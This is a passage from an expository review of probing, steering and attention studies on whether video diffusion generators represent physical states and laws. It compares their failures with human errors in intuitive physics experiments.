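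Ghorbani tested this idea on 360 IntPhys clips with the autoencoder of Wan 2.1. Linear probes on the latent performed near chance, even when they kept the order of the frames. Ghorbani then divided the picture into a 4 × 4 grid and gave a linear probe the absolute value of each frame-to-frame change. This probe identified the possible clip in 77.9% of matched pairs. Adding the original grid values raised this to 79.6%, and the probe with both inputs correctly labelled 62.1% of single clips.

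The latent therefore did contain evidence of plausibility. WAN's transformer may still add important processing, since 62% is well below the accuracy of Esmati's probes. It may turn scattered changes into something a linear probe can detect, and a generator with a world model would have to do something similar. But the probe's success doesn't show that this processing uses a physical rule, because some impossible events in IntPhys leave unusual local changes.

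### Why another study ranks generators lower

Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, reached a less favourable result for generators. They compared LTX-Video with V-JEPA and VideoMAE models. They used linear probes and small neural networks on averaged activations, and a more powerful "attentive" probe that receives the activations for each part of the clip separately and can learn which parts to compare across space and time.

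The table gives the percentage each model got right on IntPhys 2 and on Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), a collection of closely matched clips. For IntPhys 2, a probe had to rank both possible clips of a scene above both impossible ones, which would happen one time in six by guessing. For MVP, it had to label both clips of a pair correctly.

| Model | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive |
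|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 94.4 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 89.9 |
| LTX-Video | 49.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 83.0 |

Most of the disagreement with Esmati and colleagues comes from the choice of probe. With linear probes, LTX-Video was close to the best encoder on IntPhys 2, where Esmati's generators were also level with the encoders. It came first on MVP, and more than half of the MVP pairs that Punzo and colleagues used come from InfLevel, one of the two benchmarks on which Esmati's generators led. When the probes were small neural networks applied to the averaged activations, the V-JEPA models scored 72% to 88% on MVP and LTX-Video scored 69%, but the VideoMAE models still trailed LTX-Video. The results on IntPhys 2 were mixed. The attentive probe was the only one with which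 every encoder beat LTX-Video on both benchmarks.

V-JEPA's averaged activations therefore seem to contain information that a linear probe can't read. The encoders may also keep useful detail about individual places and moments, which averaging destroys. The attentive probe may also do part of the physical comparison itself, so a high score may not reflect only what the model has computed. Punzo and colleagues found that the attentive probe scored poorly when trained on random labels. This rules out success by memorising the benchmark's structure, but the probe could still be doing part of the comparison.

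The number of frames may also matter. Esmati and colleagues gave LTX-Video 97 frames per clip, but Punzo and colleagues gave every model 16. A generator's autoencoder merges neighbouring frames, so with 16 frames the attentive probe had few separate moments to compare in LTX-Video.

The IntPhys 2 ranking is uncertain because the test set had only 51 scenes and V-JEPA 2's attentive score had a standard deviation of about 12 points across training runs. Shuffling the frames made no difference to V-JEPA 2.1's linear or attentive score on IntPhys 2, so those scores didn't depend on the order of events. On MVP, however, shuffling cut LTX-Video's attentive score by 49 points, so that probe did rely on the order.

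### Speed and gravity at the ball's own position

A label such as "impossible" could depend on many cues, so Kneifl and colleagues instead looked for physical quantities whose exact values they knew. They rendered 200 clips each of a rolling ball, two colliding balls and a ball in flight. They tested Wan 2.1 (14 billion parameters), CogVideoX-1.5 (5 billion) and Open-Sora 2.0 (11 billion). Each model received an empty prompt, the clean first frame and a noisy latent of the whole clip.

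A diffusion transformer divides the latent into small patches and computes a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch. Kneifl and colleagues averaged the tokens in a disc around the ball, using its true position from the simulator, and fitted linear probes to the averages. As a baseline, they fitted the same kind of probe to the model's input in the same disc. The table gives R² on unseen clips when the latent was half noise.

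| Quantity | Wan | Wan's input | CogVideoX | CogVideoX's input | Open-Sora | Open-Sora's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling speed | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Rolling direction (x component) | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Gravity | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Launch angle | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| Total momentum of two balls | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
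| Angle between two balls' paths | 0.54 | −0.05 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

A viewer can calculate a ball's acceleration under gravity from its position at three moments, so the clean clip contains this information. But averaging over the disc discards the disc's position, which makes the acceleration hard to recover from the input. The acceleration can be recovered from the same kind of average over the activations, so the transformer must have combined information from several moments and stored something closely related to the acceleration in the ball's tokens. Even the tokens of a single latent frame gave an R² of 0.41 to 0.81 for gravity, compared with 0.07 to 0.12 for the clean latent of that frame.

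The information was concentrated around the ball. The disc covered only 1% to 2% of the tokens, and averaging over all the tokens instead lowered the gravity score to between 0.13 and 0.23. A disc that mirrored the ball's movement on the other side of the picture retained some information about direction, possibly because following the ball's path reveals some of it. A disc fixed at the mirrored starting point retained much less.

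The gravity in these clips was between 0.14 and 0.26 m/s², roughly 38 to 70 times weaker than on Earth, so that the ball wouldn't reach the ground before the clip ended. The probes therefore measured the ball's acceleration in the clip, which may differ from what the generator would produce by itself. For example, Khanbayov and Kurban found that the falls generated by an earlier CogVideoX model hardly changed when they prompted it for stronger or weaker gravity.

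In the collision clips, each ball had one speed before contact and another after it. Tokens from before the collision carried information about the later speed, with scores 51% to 80% as high as those for tokens from after it. The model had received a noisy version of the whole clip, and late frames can influence early ones, so this information may have come from the frames after the collision rather than from prediction.

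### Transfer to new scenes

A probe could succeed by learning some peculiarity of the training scenes. Kneifl and colleagues therefore tested their probes on scenes with a different floor, a rolling can or a side view, and on a collision scene with five balls. Without retraining, the probes were often inaccurate (median R² 0.16), but their estimates usually rose and fell with the true values (median correlation 0.90).

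Such a probe may rank values correctly but put them on the wrong scale. For example, if it gives readings of 3, 5 and 7 for true speeds of 1, 2 and 3, subtracting 1 and dividing by 2 corrects them all. Kneifl and colleagues fitted a correction of this form to ten clips from each new scene, leaving the rest of the probe unchanged. The median R² was then 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, only slightly below their scores in the original scenes, but Open-Sora's score fell from 0.84 to 0.30.

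The correction uses labelled clips from the new scene, so the probes transfer only with some help. Still, two adjustable numbers can't create a relation between the readings and the true speeds. For Wan and CogVideoX, the results suggest that the activations represent some physical quantities in a similar way across scenes. Transfer was weakest for the new camera angle. Open-Sora's probes also did well within one set of scenes but failed to transfer, so good results within one set don't show that a probe will work in others.

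### Reversing a rolling ball

To test whether a generator uses the direction it represents, Kneifl and colleagues changed its activations while it was making a video. They chose 52 random starting noises from which the generators normally made a ball roll left. During the first 10 of 40 denoising steps, they turned the activations of one block about a quarter of the way towards the pattern that their probe associated with rolling right. As controls, they separately tried the opposite change and a prompt asking for the ball to roll right.

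| Intervention and outcome | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push to the right: ball rolls right | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Prompt asks for right: ball rolls right | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Push to the left: ball rolls right | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Push to the left: ball still clearly rolls left | 77% | 50% | 33% |

The first and third rows are good evidence that this part of the activations affects the ball's direction. If the push had merely disrupted the video, pushing left should also have sent some balls to the right. For CogVideoX and Open-Sora, the push was far more effective than the prompt. With only 52 starting points, Wan's smaller advantage could be due to chance.

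The last row shows that the intervention often disturbed more than the ball's direction. Pushing a ball left when it already rolls left should change little, but in Open-Sora two-thirds of these balls no longer had a clear leftward path. In those clips, the tracking program either couldn't classify the motion or classified it as neither left nor right. The intervention therefore falls short of Harding's requirement that it leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

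The transfer and steering experiments also used different kinds of patterns. The probes that transferred between scenes used a single pattern for the average of the ball's tokens, while the successful push used a separate pattern for every position in every latent frame. Such a detailed pattern could work by placing the ball further to the right in later frames, without changing any general representation of direction. When Kneifl and colleagues pushed every token with one averaged pattern, the video broke down before the ball changed course. Nobody has yet shown that the representation that transfers to new scenes is also the one the generator uses.

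The researchers didn't get usable steering for speed, gravity or momentum, so the experiment supports claim (b), a used state, only for left and right in one simple scene. For gravity, which has the most impressive readings, the evidence supports only claim (a), a readable state.

### States without laws

Neither main study shows that the generators represent the laws that connect physical states. The simulator made every collision in Kneifl's clips conserve momentum, so a network that only recorded each ball's motion from the clip would contain the right momentum before and after the collision, without any rule that the two must be equal. Kneifl and colleagues also distinguish states from laws and leave the question of laws for later work.

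Researchers could test whether the generator applies a physical law by giving it clips in which the second ball leaves a collision too fast. If the probe reads the excessive speed shown in the clip, the activations are just tracking the clip. If the reading shifts towards the physically correct speed, particularly when noise hides much of the clip, the generator may be applying a rule. A more direct test would be to increase a ball's represented speed, which should move it proportionally further in each later frame and, in a collision, also change the speed of the ball it hits.

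### How a ball can get stuck in mid-air

Most probing studies examine clips supplied by researchers. In *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead followed a generator's own videos as they went wrong. They mainly studied videos that the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan 2.1 generated from one prompt about a basketball that falls and bounces, using different starting noises.

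Researchers looked at attention, the operation through which each part of the video takes in information from the prompt and from other parts. Early in denoising, each frame had several candidate positions for the ball. By about step 5 of 50, before any clear picture existed, one position usually dominated in every frame, so the ball's path was nearly fixed. Later steps mostly added detail.

According to Li and colleagues, errors arise because patches attend too strongly to the same place in other frames. Wan uses rotary position embedding, which rotates parts of each token's numbers by an angle that depends on the patch's position, so patches that are far apart in the picture tend to match less well. If a few frames settle early on a ball high in the air, they make the other frames more likely to place the ball nearby.

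In one failed video, a low position for the ball was the strongest candidate in latent frame 14 at step 2. By step 3, a higher position was firmly established in latent frame 10. The corresponding high position in frame 14 then scored above the low one, 0.33 to 0.21, on the researchers' measure of how strongly positions in different frames support each other. In the finished video, the ball bounced in mid-air and stopped.

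Li and colleagues weakened the effect by multiplying horizontal and vertical positions by a factor below 1 in the first five steps. With a factor of 0.75, for example, patches eight places apart interact as if they were six apart. On VideoPhy, a benchmark with 343 prompts, this change raised Wan's score for physical common sense from 29.5% to 39.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning alone raised it to 35.6%, and combining the two raised it to 42.0%.

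This supports the view that the design of attention causes some physical errors, but not Li and colleagues' suggestion that it causes most of them. Rewriting the prompts without changing the attention raised the score more, to 44.3%, and doing both raised it to 58.9%. Li and colleagues also describe the high position as overriding the model's physical knowledge, but the lower position's early lead may have been luck, since the lead switched between candidates without a stable pattern in the first few steps.

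Their experiments also show that activations can mislead researchers about what a part of the model does. The generator has many attention heads, parts of a layer that each distribute attention in their own way. Disabling a small group of heads that attended to the ball's path made the path collapse, but disabling another group that also clearly followed the path left it almost unchanged. A researcher who looked only at the attention patterns would have thought both groups were planning the motion.

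### Does a generator know more than it shows?

The phrase is true in an interesting sense only if the activations contain correct information that the generator then fails to put into its video. Esmati and colleagues didn't test this directly. They showed that activations for supplied clips distinguish possible from impossible events, and compared that with generators' known tendency to make mistakes. But recognising an error in a finished clip is easier than avoiding one when generating a new clip.

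A direct test would examine the generator's activations when it makes a physical mistake, such as drawing a ball that hangs in the air. A probe trained to read the ball's speed from activations might give zero, which would agree with the faulty video. If it gave the speed of a falling ball, and researchers ruled out errors in the probe, the generator would have represented motion that it didn't show.

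Even then, the comparison with the output has to be fair. At every denoising step, a generator has an implicit estimate of the finished clip:

estimated clean latent = z − k·v(z, k, c)

The network computes this estimate from its activations and the noisy latent. A simple probe of the estimate may miss information it contains, just as the linear probe missed the changes in Wan's latent. Ghorbani therefore asked how much information the activations add to the estimate when researchers probe both equally carefully.

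The test used two kinds of motion generator, MDM and MotionDiffuse, which turn a sentence into the joint positions of a moving human body. They produce no video, but the joint positions make it possible to calculate balance, flight and rate of fall exactly. After a fifth of the denoising steps in one version of MDM, a linear probe on the best layer predicted the final motion's balance with an R² of 0.84. Calculating balance directly from MDM's current estimate of the motion gave 0.78. By the usual standard, MDM's activations would seem to contain more information about the final balance than its current estimate does.

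The advantage disappeared with more flexible, carefully tuned predictors, which reached an R² of 0.889 from the estimate, 0.863 from the layer, and 0.889 from both together. The same procedure detected a weak artificial signal that Ghorbani planted in the layer, so it could have detected a small amount of extra information about balance. The layer also added essentially nothing to predictions of whether the body was in flight.

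The rate at which jumping bodies fell was an exception. Adding the layer raised R² from 0.35 to 0.43 after a fifth of the steps, but the gain shrank to 0.04 after two-fifths and to less than 0.02 after three-fifths. The gain was smaller in MotionDiffuse and vanished in one of two repeat fits. For a short time, MDM seemed to carry information about the fall that Ghorbani couldn't yet read from its estimate, but most of this information reached the estimate before the motion was finished.

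Video generators are much larger and may behave differently. Ghorbani proposes repeating the comparison on them using the fall of a tracked object. Until someone does, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that some physical information is easier to read from a generator's activations than from its input or output, though it may be present in both.

### Using probes to discard bad videos

A probe can be useful even if it reveals no hidden knowledge. In *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026) trained probes on generated videos that people had rated for physical common sense. These videos contain mistakes that generators actually make, whereas the violations in IntPhys are staged. The researchers added noise to the videos' latents and passed the noisy latents through CogVideoX-2B.

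The signal was much weaker than on IntPhys. The best linear probe in their comparison of layers had an AUC of 0.638, compared with 0.537 for the same probe on the noisy latent. A somewhat more complex probe reached up to 0.68. General picture quality didn't explain the signal, but the probes did worse on videos from a generator they weren't trained on. Their AUC averaged 0.611 when the training and test videos came from the same generator, and 0.538 when they came from different ones. Like Sarkar and colleagues' geometry classifiers, the probes may have learned patterns specific to particular generators.

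Tang and colleagues used a probe to choose among unfinished videos, after training it on videos from the same generator. Their method starts four videos, keeps the two with the best scores after 20 of 50 denoising steps, and keeps one after 30. This takes 120 steps in total (20 × 4 + 10 × 2 + 20 × 1), compared with 200 for finishing all four. On CogVideoX-2B, the resulting videos were as physically consistent as those chosen by the same kind of probe from four finished videos, and took 37% less time to produce. Selection helped little on CogVideoX-5B, where using the probe's score to adjust the video during denoising worked better.

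Ghorbani found a smaller saving for motion generators, partly because of a stricter comparison, in which a user finishes one motion, checks it for a floating body and starts again only if necessary. Compared with this, stopping bad attempts early saved 3% to 10% of the computation, and even a perfect detector would have saved at most 23%. A simple check for floating in the current estimate worked about as well as a trained probe on the activations. Tang and colleagues did not compare their probe with such a check, so it isn't clear that their system needs to read the activations.

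## People who fail the same tests

Psychologists have given people several tests that resemble the ones generators fail, and people do badly on some of them. Almost everyone still thinks people have a working grasp of the world, because they can cross a busy road, stack dishes and catch a ball. If breaking a physical rule proved that a system has no world model, it would prove the same about a person who broke that rule.

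### Shadows and reflections

Nightingale, Wade, Farid and colleagues (2019), in *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?*, tested whether people notice errors that Farid's constructions would expose. They rendered city scenes from a 3D model and, in half of the pictures, gave one lamppost the shadow it would have cast if the light were 800 metres further left or right. The 102 participants knew which lamppost to judge and that each scene had a single light source, and they had no time limit. They still accepted 54% of the wrong shadows and rejected 25% of the correct ones.

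Other participants judged the reflection of a street sign in a smooth building front. In the wrong versions, the line from the sign to its reflection missed the correct vanishing point by at most a few degrees.

| Task | Correct answers | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Is the lamppost's shadow consistent with the others? | 61% | 50% |
| Which of 11 versions has the correct shadow? | 25% | 9% |
| Is the reflection consistent? (wrong by about 1°) | 50% | 50% |
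| Is the reflection consistent? (wrong by about 2.4°) | 62% | 50% |
| Is the reflection consistent? (wrong by about 3.5°) | 73% | 50% |

The vanishing point was also nearer the centre of the picture in the last two experiments, so the size of the error may not fully explain the better scores.

People don't seem to have used the geometry at all. Their success at spotting wrong shadows didn't depend on how far the shadow's line missed the light source, but it rose slightly with the angle by which the shadow was turned in the picture. Nightingale and colleagues suggest that the visual system discards shadows at an early stage, so people have little opportunity to learn how they should fall. If so, carelessness alone doesn't explain the failure. People's representation of a street would lack the light's exact position, although they could still walk around the lamppost.

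In two further experiments, people placed the shadow themselves, which is closer to what a generator does. When they could rotate it around the base of the lamppost, 51% of the shadows were within 10° of the correct position. When they could also change its size, 46% were. The typical error was about 10°. In the tests by Giroux and colleagues, the best generator's light direction was off by a median of 11°. One angle is measured in the picture and the other in the room, so the figures don't show whether people or the generator did better. But an error of roughly this size is compatible with having a world model.

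People are better at spotting large errors. Nightingale and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Farid and Bravo in which people spotted nearly every picture whose shadows ran in opposite directions. Some of the generated street scenes that Sarkar and colleagues examined had errors of this kind.

### Curved tubes and dropped cannonballs

People also make mistakes about motion. *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces* (McCloskey, Caramazza and Green, 1980) presents a well-known problem in which people draw the path of a ball after it rolls out of a spiral tube. Nothing pushes the ball sideways once it is out, so it should travel in a straight line. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many people, including physics students, draw a path that keeps curving.

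Many also draw the wrong path for a cannonball dropped from a moving airship, such as a straight line down. Ignoring air resistance, the ball keeps the airship's forward speed. If the airship is 80 metres up and moving at 20 metres per second, the ball falls for about four seconds and lands about 80 metres ahead of where it was dropped. McCloskey and Caramazza attributed such answers to a belief resembling the medieval theory of impetus, in which a moving object carries an internal force that keeps it on its course and gradually runs out.

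Lack of experience doesn't explain the curved paths well. In *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986) gave the tube problem to college students and to children aged 4 to 12. Preschoolers and kindergartners did as well as the college students, but school-age children did worse, although they had seen more moving objects than the younger children.

The result also depends on how people are tested. Adults choose the correct path more often when they see the ball move than when they see still drawings, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that such errors largely disappear in realistic moving scenes. *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief* reports that people were more accurate when they had to catch a real ball coming out of the tube. An experimenter who tested these people only with drawings might have concluded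 that they had no usable rule for the ball's motion.

However, catching a ball or recognising its correct path may be easier than producing that path. Someone trying to catch a ball can watch it leave the tube and correct their hand, and someone choosing between animations doesn't have to produce the path. Similarly, generators can denoise a possible clip better than an impossible one but still generate impossible videos.

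### A physics engine in the head

In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) proposed that people predict physical events by running approximate simulations, much as a video game does. For example, someone judging whether a tower of blocks will fall can't see exactly where each block is, so their mind starts from several slightly different versions of the tower. It moves each version forward in small steps using approximate physical laws, then counts how many fall. If 8 of 10 fall, the person judges that the real tower has an 80% chance of falling.

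A simulation of this kind can give wrong answers even if its laws are perfect, because it starts from imprecise estimates of where objects are. Suppose a block 10 centimetres wide sits on another of the same width, with its centre 4.5 centimetres to one side of the lower block's centre. The block is stable, since it would tip over only if that distance were more than 5 centimetres. But if people's estimates of the distance vary with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, about 31% of the simulated blocks will fall.

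Battaglia and colleagues found that one model of this type fitted people's judgments in five different tasks and reproduced several of their illusions and biases. Other researchers have since used similar models to predict where people expect a ball to go on a table with bumpers, or how they expect a poured liquid to divide. Errors can therefore be evidence for a world model when it predicts which errors people will make. Most tests of generators count errors without predicting which ones will occur.

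### Judgments that a simulation shouldn't produce

Some human errors are harder to explain by noisy simulation. In *Limits on the Use of Simulation in Physical Reasoning*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2019) argue that any workable simulation must track every interacting object and advance them all through time together. They tested whether people do this when making physical judgments.

In one experiment, 100 people saw an unstable tower of ten blocks and four pictures of collapsed towers, and had to pick the one that could have come from that tower. In the wrong pictures, the researchers had added, removed or altered blocks. People chose correctly 45% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They were right 59% of the time when each wrong picture lacked one block, but only 33% of the time when each had an extra block. The original tower stayed on the screen, so people could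 have solved many of these problems by counting blocks.

In another experiment, people watched the first two seconds of clips in which, for example, two balls rolled down separate sets of ramps, and predicted which would reach the ground first. They got 4.8 of 12 right on average, fewer than the 6 expected from guessing. The researchers had chosen scenes in which the eventual loser seemed to be ahead when the clip stopped, so the low score suggests that people often picked whichever was ahead. Because the scenes were selected this way, the result doesn't show how often people make this mistake in ordinary life.

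People can judge two physical events together to be more likely than one of them alone. In *Broken Physics* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2020), 60 people watched short clips of a pink ball falling towards a hole in a lawn while a cannonball flew towards it. On average, they gave the pink ball a 37.4% chance of ending up on the grass. They gave a 44.7% chance that the cannonball would hit the pink ball and the pink ball would then end up on the grass.

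This is impossible, because the second outcome is one way for the first to happen. If the pink ball ends up on the grass in 8 of 20 simulations, at most 8 can include both that and the cannonball hitting it. Separate sets of simulations for the two questions could differ by chance, but the more specific outcome wouldn't consistently be more frequent. People made the same error with two other wordings of the question, so a misunderstanding of "and then" doesn't explain it. However, *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* reports that the error appears in some kinds of scene but not others.

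Bass and co-authors (2022) defend a version of the simulation theory in which people simulate only the parts of a scene they consider relevant. Someone asked only about the pink ball might leave out the cannonball, and in that simulation the pink ball drops into the hole. Mentioning the cannonball adds it to the simulation, where it can knock the pink ball onto the grass. Ludwin-Peery's later scenes partly fit this explanation. The gap between the two judgments was 10.1 percentage points for two flying balls that might collide, but only 3.7 points for a single ball that might bounce off a barrier. Another test asked whether a tower would stay standing, with or without adding that one of its blocks was heavy, and the gap was 4.8 points. That result is harder to explain because people could hardly leave the block out of the tower.

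Whichever explanation is right, these people's answers about one scene don't agree with each other. They would fail the strictest reading of claim (c), which requires general rules whose answers agree. This is a reason to treat coherence as a matter of degree, including in all-or-nothing comparisons like those of Vafa, Chen and colleagues.

Gary Marcus, who denies that Sora has learned physics, also doubts that people reason about the physical world largely by running accurate simulations. *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* (Davis, Marcus and colleagues, 2021) argues against that claim. People could still understand the world if the claim were false. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues give the example of shaking a closed can half full of sand. A simple rule about closed containers is enough to know that the sand will stay inside, without simulating every grain.

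A generator might also combine such rules with a rough representation of the scene. In that case, errors that rule out a detailed simulator would not rule out a more limited world model. *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (2025) proposes that people combine simulation with shortcuts, but psychologists have not reached a consensus.

### Competence, performance and fair tests

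The distinction between competence and performance, which Millière and Rathkopf apply to language models, comes from Noam Chomsky's work in linguistics. Someone who says "I swimmed" by accident still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020) explains in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* how psychologists use this distinction to compare different kinds of mind. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. They may drop toys because they have poor control of their hands.

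A fairer test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that might be only because they lack the right vocal tract. So researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar, which made it much more reasonable to conclude that the ability itself was missing.

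Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, each with an example from image recognition:

- Give the machine human limits. Changes to a picture that people can't see may fool an image classifier. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of several classifiers, the changes needed to fool them also made a cat look more like a dog to people.
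- Give people the machine's limits. Some classifiers label patterns of noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People who had to choose from the classifier's labels agreed with it more often than chance would predict.
- Adapt the task to each. People's recognition of an object collapses when a small picture of part of it shrinks slightly further. Classifiers seemed to lack this sharp drop, but they showed it when researchers selected the picture fragments for them.

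The same methods would improve video tests. Some models in the IntPhys 2 comparison received only 16 frames, so a fairer comparison would show people the same 16 frames. Li, Wang and colleagues already adapted the task to the generator in their lamp experiments, and HunyuanVideo did much better with two seconds of footage than with one frame. Similarly, people are better at catching a ball than at drawing its path, although in both cases the easier task also provides more information about the motion.

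Even a fair test may be scored against an inflated idea of human ability, a tendency Buckner calls "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. Anyone who faults a generator because its shadow lines miss a common point by a few degrees should first check how many people would notice the error.

But people's failures don't excuse every failure by a generator. Psychologists credit people with competence despite their failures because they have other evidence for it, such as successful catches and babies' looking times. Crediting a generator in the same way requires similar evidence from probes, interventions or better results on a fairer test. Some human excuses also don't apply to generators. A person may draw a crooked countertop because they never learned perspective or can't control the pencil, but developers train generators on enormous numbers of pictures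 in order to produce pictures.

### Which failures people share

Human error rates can replace some of the invented numbers in the first section's odds calculation. If a system with a world model would fail as often as people do, and a system without one would guess, then one wrong answer should multiply the odds that a world model is missing by the guessing error rate divided by the human error rate.

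| Test | People's error rate | Guessing error rate | Odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection wrong by about 1° | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Shadow of a lamppost | 39% | 50% | 1.3 |
| Collapsed tower of ten blocks | 55% | 75% | 1.4 |
| Reflection wrong by about 3.5° | 27% | 50% | 1.9 |
| IntPhys 2, main set | 3.6% | 50% | 14 |

A wrong answer about subtle geometry therefore provides almost no evidence. The factor of 14 for IntPhys 2 is based on the majority of three viewers' votes. If those votes were independent, a single viewer would be wrong about 11% of the time, which would lower the factor to about 4. The task in these tests is also to judge pictures and clips rather than generate them, so the factors don't apply directly to generated videos.

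Errors about vanishing objects don't always count heavily, because people often overlook a missing object even though they know that objects don't vanish. People failed to notice missing blocks in Ludwin-Peery's towers, and those who rated single clips from the original IntPhys had error rates of 30% to 47% when the change happened behind a screen. At those rates, a wrong answer would multiply the odds by only 1.1 to 1.7.

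Overlooking a disappearance is different from predicting one. People who draw a curved path for the ball leaving the tube still draw one ball on one continuous path. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people and other animals understand early in development that objects persist, hold together and can't pass through each other. Generating a video is more like predicting than overlooking, because the generator has to put something in every frame. If the only ball in a scene vanishes in plain view, or two balls merge into one, the generator has made an error that people hardly ever make when they predict what will happen.

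The number of objects matters as well. Someone sketching a collapsed tower from memory might draw nine blocks instead of ten, so one lost block in a generated pile of rubble is weak evidence that the generator lacks a world model. The walnut videos from Veo 3, in which something usually passed through the aquarium's glass, are stronger evidence because there were few objects to track. The prompt asked for the walnut to come out, which may have made that ending more likely. But a person asked to draw the same scene would probably have shown a hand reaching over the rim.
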